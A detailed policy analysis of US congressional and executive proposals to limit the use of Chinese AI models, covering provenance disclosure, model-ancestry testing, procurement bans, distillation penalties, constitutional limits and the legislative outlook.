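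Amazon built and released Ergo, a competitive model, without the proposed programme, which weakens the case for subsidising large companies. Public money would probably add more at universities, non-profits and start-ups. Large companies that sell chips and computing would still benefit indirectly. Nvidia and 24 other companies, none of which sells access to a closed frontier model, signed the July letter in favour of open weights, according to James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

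The idea has support inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that developing more open-source AI in America was key to competing with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

### Misuse of American open models

China can download American open models too. In 2024 Reuters found that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had used Meta's Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce that in China. American open models would also show Chinese developers how American developers design large models, and Chinese developers could train their own models on the outputs without opening fraudulent accounts.

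How much harm a new American model adds depends on which models are already available. Ergo trails Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it gives the Chinese military little that Chinese models don't already offer. The objection would become much stronger if the initiative produced the world's best open-weight model. Criminals also have an alternative already, GLM-5.3, but would welcome a better model.

In 2024, NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about open models' risks and keep the ability to respond quickly. That advice left open the option of restricting weights later, but restrictions can only prevent future releases.

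Testing before release would therefore be more useful, but the administration left open-weight models out of its AI risk review. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* links the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. Even without changing the review, the government could require cyber and biological tests of any model trained on federal computers, and withhold permission to publish the weights if the results were bad enough. This would not cover privately funded releases such as Ergo.

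### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

A subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee took a small step towards supporting American open models on 1 September 2026, when it passed H.R. 10152, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. The bill was one of 12 on that day's agenda, according to House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026). Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, had introduced it as its only sponsor, according to the Congressional Record on govinfo.

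The bill would direct the Commerce Department to find out what keeps people from adopting American open models, work with companies and start-ups, and develop policies to help. Rep. Gabe Evans (2026) says the department would also have to assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries. These include risks to Americans' data and to supply chains, inaccurate or censored answers, weak safeguards, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The department would publish its findings and compare the foreign models with American open models on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance.

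Evans's summary mentions no money or computing power for developers, so the bill would do little to build the models the chairmen want. The adoption comparison could be the bill's most useful part if the department surveyed ordinary companies instead of relying on download counts.

The bill's definition of an American open model could be hard to apply to American models built on Chinese ones. It covers models that US persons develop and make available, and excludes those that a covered nation, or an entity it controls, developed or made available. An American company that fine-tunes Qwen and publishes the result has arguably developed a model, but Alibaba developed most of what is in it. The department would be promoting Chinese base models under American names if it counted such models as American, and would need a reliable way to trace each model's origins if it excluded them.

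The bill still has to pass the full committee, the House and the Senate. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. If the bill isn't enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and Evans or another member would have to reintroduce it.

### What an AI bill of materials would contain

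The committees want a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials, according to Smalley. The standard would specify what developers record about a model's origins, and sellers would give buyers that record in the bill of materials. The two main formats for listing software components, CycloneDX and SPDX, added fields for AI models in 2023 and 2024, respectively, so the government would not have to invent a format.

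Suppose the furniture retailer sells its support assistant to other shops. It started from a compressed copy of one of Alibaba's smaller models and trained it on 4,000 past replies. A useful entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Support Assistant 2.1, sold by the retailer | Any buyer |
| Base model | Qwen3-8B, Alibaba, China, April 2025 | Someone with access to the assistant's weights |
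| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Anyone |
| Source of files | Unsloth's 4-bit copy on Hugging Face, with download date and hash | Anyone, while the file remains online |
| Base model's training data | Not published by Alibaba | Only Alibaba |
| Later training | 4,000 customer replies, May 2026 | An auditor with the retailer's records |
| Final weights | Hash of the finished file | An auditor with access to the server |
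| Hosting | American cloud provider; outside connections blocked | An auditor with access to the server |
| Security tests | Dates, methods and results | Anyone who can repeat them |

A shop that buys the assistant can see that it contains a Chinese model and that customers' messages stay in the United States. The shop can also see which version to look up if someone finds a flaw in Qwen3-8B. If the shop builds the assistant into its own product, it should pass on the whole entry.

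The entry lists the base model and the later changes separately because a single "country of origin" field would leave out too much. DeepSeek's retrained versions of Llama, for example, would need both Meta and DeepSeek in their history. Gogia, a technology analyst quoted by longform.social, argues that companies should record the base model, its derivative history, the datasets and the hosting location, and update the record continuously. The retailer would have to change its entry whenever it retrained the assistant.

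The administration is considering a much simpler plan that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story published two days before the committees' report. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

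The public would learn little from a notice on Airbnb's website, since the company's chief executive has already talked about Qwen. Such a notice would also look much the same whether a company runs Qwen on an American server or sends customers' messages to China. A bill of materials would embarrass fewer companies, but it gives a buyer the details to tell these cases apart.

### Lessons from software bills of materials

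A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program, many of which its seller did not write. President Biden's May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity promoted such lists. Two months later, NTIA published their minimum contents, including each component's supplier, name, version and relationship to the other components. NTIA also asked sellers to state what they did not know about the components. An AI bill of materials would need to do the same for training data.

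The value of these lists became clear that December, when researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a small piece of free software inside thousands of products. Many organisations didn't know where they were running it. One federal department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response. A reliable list would have shortened the search, and it could also help a company that had to find every copy of Qwen in its systems.

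But software lists are often incomplete, even when a program generates them. Yu and colleagues (2024) ran four popular generators on 7,876 open-source projects and found that the lists were inconsistent and that all four generators left out components. They also showed how an attacker could exploit the differences to hide a malicious component.

Models are harder to list automatically than software components, because software projects usually contain files that name the components they need, while a model's weights don't include a list of the models they were derived from. The accompanying configuration file often names the model family, but an engineer can edit it in seconds. An AI bill of materials therefore depends more than a software one on what the seller knows and is willing to write down.

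The committees are proposing a new inventory shortly after the administration relaxed its approach to an older one, the software bill of materials. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a government-wide requirement that software suppliers attest to their security practices, and let each agency decide whether to ask for a bill of materials.

### The cost to small firms

The retailer could complete its own entry in about an hour if its engineers kept notes. Finding Chinese models in purchased software takes longer. A company that spent one hour on each of 200 software suppliers, at $100 an hour, would pay $20,000. That is a minor expense for DoorDash but a significant one for a firm with ten employees. Many of the smaller firm's suppliers might also ignore its letters.

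Exempting small firms from the requirement could also affect their large customers. If a start-up didn't have to name its base model, every bank that bought its product would lack that information. It would make more sense for Congress to require all sellers to pass on the information they already have, and to require only large companies and critical infrastructure operators to seek any that is missing, though the retailer would still have to write its one entry.

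Disclosure could also deter companies from using models that are safe for their purpose. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models and says companies across industry benefit from lower AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A bill of materials is compatible with that request as long as buyers and officials respond to a Chinese base model by asking questions rather than rejecting every product that contains one.

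### Identifying a model's ancestry

Researchers have developed ways to check a seller's declaration. The most reliable methods compare the models' weights directly. Training begins from random numbers, and two models that started from different ones remain measurably different even when trained on the same data. A fine-tuned model keeps traces of its parent's starting point.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, tested all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The method worked even after long fine-tuning. They also developed a test that is harder to fool, which showed which parts of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. These tests need both models' weights, so an auditor could use them on Composer 2 only if Anysphere handed over that model's weights.

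Other tests need only the models' answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) measures how often two models continue a text in the same way and compares the result with the similarity between unrelated models. In tests on more than 600 models, the method identified 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were derived. At those rates, an auditor facing 100 products built on Qwen would miss 10 to 20 and wrongly flag roughly 4 to 10 other products.

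Those models had at most four billion parameters, so the error rates may not apply to a descendant of Kimi, which has about a trillion. A finished product also adds its own instructions and filters, which change the answers. LLMmap, a tool designed for this situation, needed as few as eight questions to identify which of 42 known model versions an application was using, with over 95% accuracy. It works best when the model is on its list, and a company's private fine-tuned version would not be.

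A determined seller can defeat many of these methods. Nasery and colleagues (2025) attacked ten published schemes for fingerprinting models and bypassed them all while keeping the models useful. Honest disputes are also hard to settle. In July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of copying Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, citing a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of that model and Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. Huawei denied it, and its engineers disputed the method. A regulator would need much better evidence than a single similarity score to fine a company.

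Distillation is the largest gap in tracing a model's origins. If an American developer trains an American base model on answers from Alibaba's Qwen, the weights show no Chinese ancestor, and a seller who lists only base models can honestly leave Qwen out. Yet CrowdStrike's test of a Llama model trained on R1's answers suggests that unsafe behaviour can pass between models this way. A provenance standard should cover the models that wrote the training data, although developers who bought the data may not know which models those were.

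A self-declared list would also miss models that employees use without permission, and models that a seller reaches through another company's API if that company switches models without notice. Random audits could catch some false declarations and would give sellers a reason to keep good records. A suspicious result should lead to a request for the training records before anyone alleges fraud.

### What CAISI can test

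The committees also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically, and CAISI has already done much of this work. It has tested the models' general ability, hacking skill, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, and whether they repeat official narratives. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and alignment with the Communist Party's positions.

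CAISI is part of NIST, which sets standards and makes measurements but does not regulate companies. CAISI can't order a developer to submit a model or stop anyone from using one. This lack of authority matters less for open-weight models, because CAISI can download a model like GLM-5.3 without asking Zhipu. To examine the weights of a closed American model, it needs the developer's cooperation. It also can't inspect Composer 2, or the private version of Qwen that Airbnb trained, by downloading them.

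It has had few resources for such a broad task. Congress gave its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million in March 2024. If each employee cost $400,000, including computing and overheads, that would pay for 25 people. Britain started its equivalent the year before with £100 million.

Computing is a minor part of the cost of many tests. Japan's exploit test of GLM-5.3 cost only $679, but it took skilled people to notice that the first score was misleading. CAISI published its assessment of the same model 34 days after Zhipu announced it, soon enough to help a bank that takes months to choose a model but too late for developers who download one the day it is released.

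In June, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte. The bill would write CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill. Cybersecurity Dive describes a draft Great American AI Act, under which NIST and the Energy Department would work with federal laboratories and private companies to create centres for testing AI security. Those centres could take on some of CAISI's work.

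Even a much larger CAISI could not test every model derived from a Chinese one, since developers upload roughly 200 new versions of Qwen to Hugging Face each day. But it could test the most popular base models, including the small ones that companies use for routine jobs, and repeat the tests when a new version comes out. With a bill of materials, the shop that bought the retailer's assistant could then look up Qwen3-8B and see what CAISI had found, though the retailer would still have to test its own version.

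## Restrictions, penalties and their prospects

With a bill of materials and government tests, buyers would still decide whether to use a Chinese model. Other recommendations would take that decision away from federal contractors and some operators of critical infrastructure, or penalize Chinese developers for distilling American models. The executive branch could carry out some of these measures under existing law.

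### Federal systems

Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a council of agencies can examine a supplier and recommend that the government stop buying its products or remove those already in government systems. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then decides whether to act for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence's office for intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

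DHS has used this power against DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes an order, dated 24 July, requiring civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they had. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies had 60 days to ask CISA for an exception, which required a "compelling justification". Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the government published the order. Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) dates the order to 26 June.

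Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's own apps and servers, but an agency would have to remove the model even if it ran the weights on an American server. To justify this, DHS offers little more than a warning that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". CrowdStrike's tests of the code R1 writes would have been better evidence.

Other federal and state rules also single out DeepSeek:

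| Measure | Status | What it covers | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's Executive Order 46 | Issued February 2025 | DeepSeek | Users of state devices and networks |
| Section 6604 of the 2026 defence act | Law since December 2025 | DeepSeek on national security systems | Intelligence agencies |
| DHS order | Issued summer 2026 | DeepSeek and products developed using it | Civilian agencies |
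| S. 765 | Pending in the Senate | DeepSeek's application and related services | Executive agencies |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Pending | All AI models from foreign adversaries | Federal agencies |

The definitions differ in ways that matter for open weights. S. 765 covers applications and services that DeepSeek's owner develops or provides, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. An agency could argue that a weights file on its own server is neither an application nor a service. Section 6604 has exceptions for national security and research, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. In banning DeepSeek, Virginia's governor cited flaws in its security and possible Chinese access to users' data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning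 use of Deepseek*.

Only the last measure in the table would stop an agency from using Qwen, Kimi or GLM. In the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), the measure's sponsor, Moolenaar, presented it as the next step after the DHS order. As introduced, it would have the same council keep a public list of foreign adversaries' AI, with exemptions for purposes such as research and testing. The committees' proposal needs a similar exemption, because CAISI can't test GLM-5.3 without downloading it. Agencies already publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. If each entry named the base model, auditors could check most of the agencies' compliance by reading the inventories.

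### A contractor with a Chinese model in its coding tool

The committees would also keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, which is harder to define. For example, a firm might write benefit-payment software for a civilian agency, and some of its programmers might use Composer 2, the Cursor model that Anysphere built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The agency would receive the finished software without ever using Cursor itself.

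The DeepSeek order doesn't affect the firm, because Moonshot made the base model. If the tool contained a DeepSeek model, it would be unclear whether the order affected the firm. Contractors may not use excluded products in performing a contract, but National Law Review points out that the officials who write federal purchasing rules have not explained what counts as "use". Read literally, the order's phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" could even cover the payment software itself.

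A newer rule also does not affect the firm. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's buying, issued a contract clause on AI that took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause applies only when the government is buying AI. Tools that a contractor uses internally are exempt unless the government gets access to them or the contracting officer decides otherwise.

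GSA's original draft, released in March, was much stricter. It prohibited "the use of foreign AI systems in the performance of GSA contracts" (quoted in Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*) and extended the ban to foreign open-source components. It would have barred the firm from using Composer 2 on a GSA contract. By June, GSA had replaced the prohibition with criteria that contractors had to satisfy as far as they could, such as choosing a model developed by an American company (Holland & Knight, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected that the government might exclude open-source AI, Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". ACT (2026), a trade association, asked GSA to exempt developers who publish weights but host no service.

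The committees therefore want something close to the rule that GSA abandoned. Nvidia's principle would exempt a Chinese model on a secure American server, which is reasonable if the worry is leaked data. But a secure server doesn't stop a model from writing flawed code, which is the main risk when it writes software for the government.

If the firm instead sold the agency a chatbot built on Qwen, it would have to comply with the GSA clause, including its conditions on foreign control. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), contractors must document their checks on subcontractors, collect written attestations from them and report a material violation within 72 hours. They don't have to pass the foreign-control conditions on to suppliers of fully open models, whose code and training data anyone can inspect. Qwen's developer publishes only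 the weights, so this exception doesn't cover it.

Under the committees' ban, the firm would have to give up Composer 2 but could keep Cursor, which offers other models. An administrator could change the setting in a few minutes, but proving compliance would be harder because nothing in a finished program reliably shows which model helped to write it. The agency would depend on Anysphere's statement about its base model and on the firm's records of what its programmers used. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's losses, so the firm would have a strong reason to ask Anysphere before signing. The ban would also need a start date, or the firm might have to rewrite code with no known faults.

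The government has gone further with other products. Under a 2018 law, it can't contract with companies that use certain Huawei equipment, even for work unrelated to the government. Its ban on TikTok also covers contractors' information technology. OPM, the federal personnel agency, lists both among the current purchasing prohibitions. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) warned that officials could extend a DeepSeek ban to all contractors, perhaps including those that sell ordinary commercial goods in very small amounts. A ban limited to contract work wouldn't affect the furniture retailer's support assistant, but if officials banned every Chinese model for all contractors, the retailer might have to explain the assistant before it could sell an agency 20 desks.

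### Critical infrastructure

The committees want to keep Chinese models out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Without the limit to high-risk functions, a ban could reach businesses much like those that Airbnb and DoorDash serve, because the federal government's 16 critical infrastructure sectors include hotels and restaurants. At a water utility, the committees' wording would presumably cover a model that sets chemical doses but not one that answers questions about bills.

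Montgomery, the security expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, expects voluntary advice to fail. He told Smalley that companies and utilities would "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". That is a good argument for a binding rule where a failure would hurt people who had no part in the decision. It is less convincing for a billing chatbot, whose faults would mostly harm the utility and annoy its customers.

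No single agency could enforce such a rule everywhere. Large electricity companies already follow mandatory security standards, including some for their suppliers, and auditors could add a question about AI models. Enforcement would be harder for water utilities, because the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, many of them very small. In 2023, after several states and water associations sued, the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew a plan for states to check these systems' cybersecurity. A small utility would probably have to rely on its software vendor.

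The Commerce Department has the broadest existing power. A 2019 presidential order lets it block transactions in foreign adversaries' technology when those transactions pose undue risks. In 2024 it stopped the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. Customers could keep their copies, but without updates these soon lost much of their value. A downloaded Qwen model needs no updates from Alibaba, so Commerce would have to ban its use as well as its supply.

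Such a ban could fail in court. Commerce's power comes from an emergency law that does not let the president restrict imports of "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A company could argue that published weights are informational materials too. Congress could remove the doubt by passing a separate law for infrastructure.

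### Sharing threat information

The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees devote about five of their twelve pages on remedies to threat information and stronger defences, more than to any other group of recommendations. These proposals will probably face the least opposition, because sharing information is usually voluntary and nobody has to stop using a model.

Sharing information could be particularly useful against distillation. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. The pattern becomes suspicious only when somebody connects the accounts, for example by noticing that hundreds of them share a payment card. If Anthropic warned OpenAI and Google about the card, they could search their own records for it.

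A 2015 law protects companies from antitrust claims and other lawsuits when they share signs of hacking. It is less clear that the law covers sharing information about a customer who pays for answers and saves them to train a model. A bipartisan bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives George Whitesides and Bob Latta would close that gap. It would exempt AI companies from antitrust law so they could respond jointly to copying, according to International Business Times' *U.S. Companies Claim China Is Using Their Tech To Build AI Models* (2026). The exemption would have to be narrow, because the companies meeting to discuss Chinese copying also lose sales to cheap Chinese models and could be tempted to discuss prices.

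For attacks on other companies, the speed of the warning matters most. The intruder behind the South Korean breaches got into several large financial institutions within days, so a warning that took a week would have come too late for most of them. In 2025 the White House called for a DHS-led centre where infrastructure operators could share information about AI threats. Membership in such centres is normally voluntary, and a bank that has just lost customers' data may prefer not to report it.

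### Penalties for distillation

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, in April. The bill targets foreign entities that extract abilities from American models through what its sponsors call industrial-scale fraud, according to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*. It would impose sanctions on them, according to PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*. The Select Committee also wanted Congress to ask the Commerce Department to "treat model extraction as industrial espionage", The Edge Singapore reported.

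Prosecutors can already bring fraud charges against people who open accounts under false names. Economic espionage is harder to prove because it requires a trade secret, and a developer that sells its model's answers to the public will struggle to show that they are secret. Few of the people involved are likely to appear in an American court, so trade restrictions would probably have more effect than prosecutions.

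The Commerce Department could add more developers to its Entity List, but Zhipu's listing did not stop it from building GLM-5.3. Full financial sanctions would be more severe. They forbid Americans to do business with a company at all, so they would end deals such as Moonshot's partnership with Fireworks AI.

Sanctions would also stop sales of American training data to the companies concerned. The chairmen want more scrutiny of that trade, IANS reports. It is a promising target because the sellers are American companies whose contracts and bank records officials can inspect. But full sanctions on Alibaba would be very disruptive, since its shares trade in New York and American investors own many of them.

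Any penalty also requires evidence against a particular company. International Business Times cites an analysis in which the software company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 because it gave similar wrong answers. But models can share mistakes for innocent reasons, such as training on the same web pages. The September advisory would also be a weak basis for sanctions because its dates are confused. The American laboratories' account records would be much better evidence, if the laboratories were willing to show them to officials and answer questions about them.

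### Common rules with allies

The last group of recommendations, titled "Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies", is about a page long. Allies have already acted against DeepSeek. In early 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked its app over privacy, and Australia banned it from government devices on security grounds. Both decisions mainly address DeepSeek's own service, and neither stops Italian or Australian companies from downloading Qwen.

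Cooperation with allied governments would help most with the intermediaries that hide who is sending requests to American models. A reseller that loses its accounts in the United States can open new ones through a company in another country. Allied governments could require such resellers to identify their customers, as banks do, and then check the resellers' records. These governments would have to pass their own laws first, since an American statute can't bind them.

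Businesses in allied countries may be reluctant to give up Chinese models. When the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to Fable and Mythos in June, these businesses lost both models overnight. Some might now want a downloaded model as a backup, and many of the best downloadable models have been Chinese.

### The First Amendment

None of the recommendations that Smalley and IANS describe would ban Americans from publishing or downloading Chinese weights. Such a ban would face a serious constitutional objection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Americans also have a right to receive foreign publications. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it.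 A researcher who downloads Kimi to study how Moonshot built it could invoke both decisions.

It is uncertain whether model weights count as speech. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute them, because people can read source code and learn from it, but nobody reads weights to find out what another person thinks. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, however, argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the Constitution protects much of what AI models write, partly because people have a right to read it. A court that accepted their view might be suspicious of a law that removed a model because of its answers about Taiwan.

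The government's best precedent is the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or close it in the United States. The justices relied on the danger that China could collect data from 170 million American users. That reasoning would support restricting DeepSeek's app much better than it would support banning weights that run on an American server and send nothing to China.

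Procurement rules avoid most of these difficulties because a government that declines to buy a product leaves everyone else free to use and publish it. In 2023 a federal judge upheld Texas's ban on TikTok on state devices and networks, even though it also restricted professors at public universities. But the government can't use its money to control what contractors say outside the funded work, as the Supreme Court held in 2013 when it struck down a condition on grants to groups fighting AIDS. A ban on Chinese models in contract work is therefore easier to defend in court than one that also covers the contractor's other business.

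A rule for infrastructure falls between these cases. It would bind private companies, but the government could defend it as a safety rule about what can control equipment such as a pump, and say that it doesn't affect what engineers may read or publish.

### Objections from companies and China

Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere did not immediately respond when Smalley asked about the report. DoorDash had answered the chairmen's July letter warmly, saying it supported American AI leadership and looked forward to explaining how it used AI safely. It mentioned "American-developed frontier models and open-weight models" without using the word "Chinese", according to Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026).

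The Chinese commentators in that article were responding to the letter, more than three months before the report. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, called the investigation "brazen interference in companies' normal commercial decisions" that could raise costs for American businesses and consumers. For many tasks, American models now cost about the same as Chinese ones, but costs could rise for a firm that had to replace a cheap model with an expensive one.

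Chinese officials have made similar complaints about specific measures. After the White House memorandum on distillation in April, China's embassy objected to "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. In July, China's Commerce Ministry promised to take "all necessary measures" if Washington imposed sanctions. China could respond by restricting exports of its newest models.

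Summarising CNBC's reporting, ChinaTechNews.com's *The AI Race Between Washington And Beijing Continues* (2026) said policymakers in July were looking for ways to limit exposure to Chinese models while businesses kept looking for cheaper tools. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) presented a choice between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Amazon's Ergo has since given large contractors a third option.

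### Prospects after January 2027

Congress had little time to act on the report in the two weeks after 20 November, which included Thanksgiving. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in early January. H.R. 8283, S. 765 and the No Adversarial AI Act will lapse then unless Congress enacts them first. The quickest way to enact a proposal is to add it to a larger bill that has to pass, as Congress did with section 6604 in last year's defence act.

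Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships. Thompson is the natural successor at Homeland Security. The Select Committee will continue only if the new House votes to recreate it, in which case Khanna would be the obvious chairman. Either committee could demand documents that the companies have so far handed over voluntarily.

Restrictions on federal use have a good chance of surviving the change, because Democrats have supported them before. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, led the 2025 effort to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Gottheimer called the company "a five-alarm national security fire". But the No Adversarial AI Act will need new Democratic backers, because its original ones, Raja Krishnamoorthi in the House and Gary Peters in the Senate, both leave those seats in January.

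Penalties for distillation also have support in both parties, and Schiff will be in the Senate majority. A ban in critical infrastructure is less likely because it would impose costs on utilities across the country, and nobody has yet shown how many of them use Chinese models. Some Democrats may also worry about how a broad campaign against Chinese technology would affect Chinese Americans. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some participants at a Select Committee hearing on economic espionage in June cautioned against sweeping anti-China measures.

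President Trump could veto any of these bills, but his administration could keep Chinese models out of federal agencies without Congress. It could issue orders against Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu under the 2018 act that it used against DeepSeek. A federal appeals court recently made such orders easier to issue. It read the act broadly when it upheld the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. The article also warns that contractors may become more careful about airing disputes with the Pentagon.

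The administration may hesitate to anger Beijing so soon after Trump's friendly meeting with Xi. DHS also waited about three months before publishing its DeepSeek order. If relations with China worsen, similar orders against the other developers could follow within months, whichever party controls Congress.
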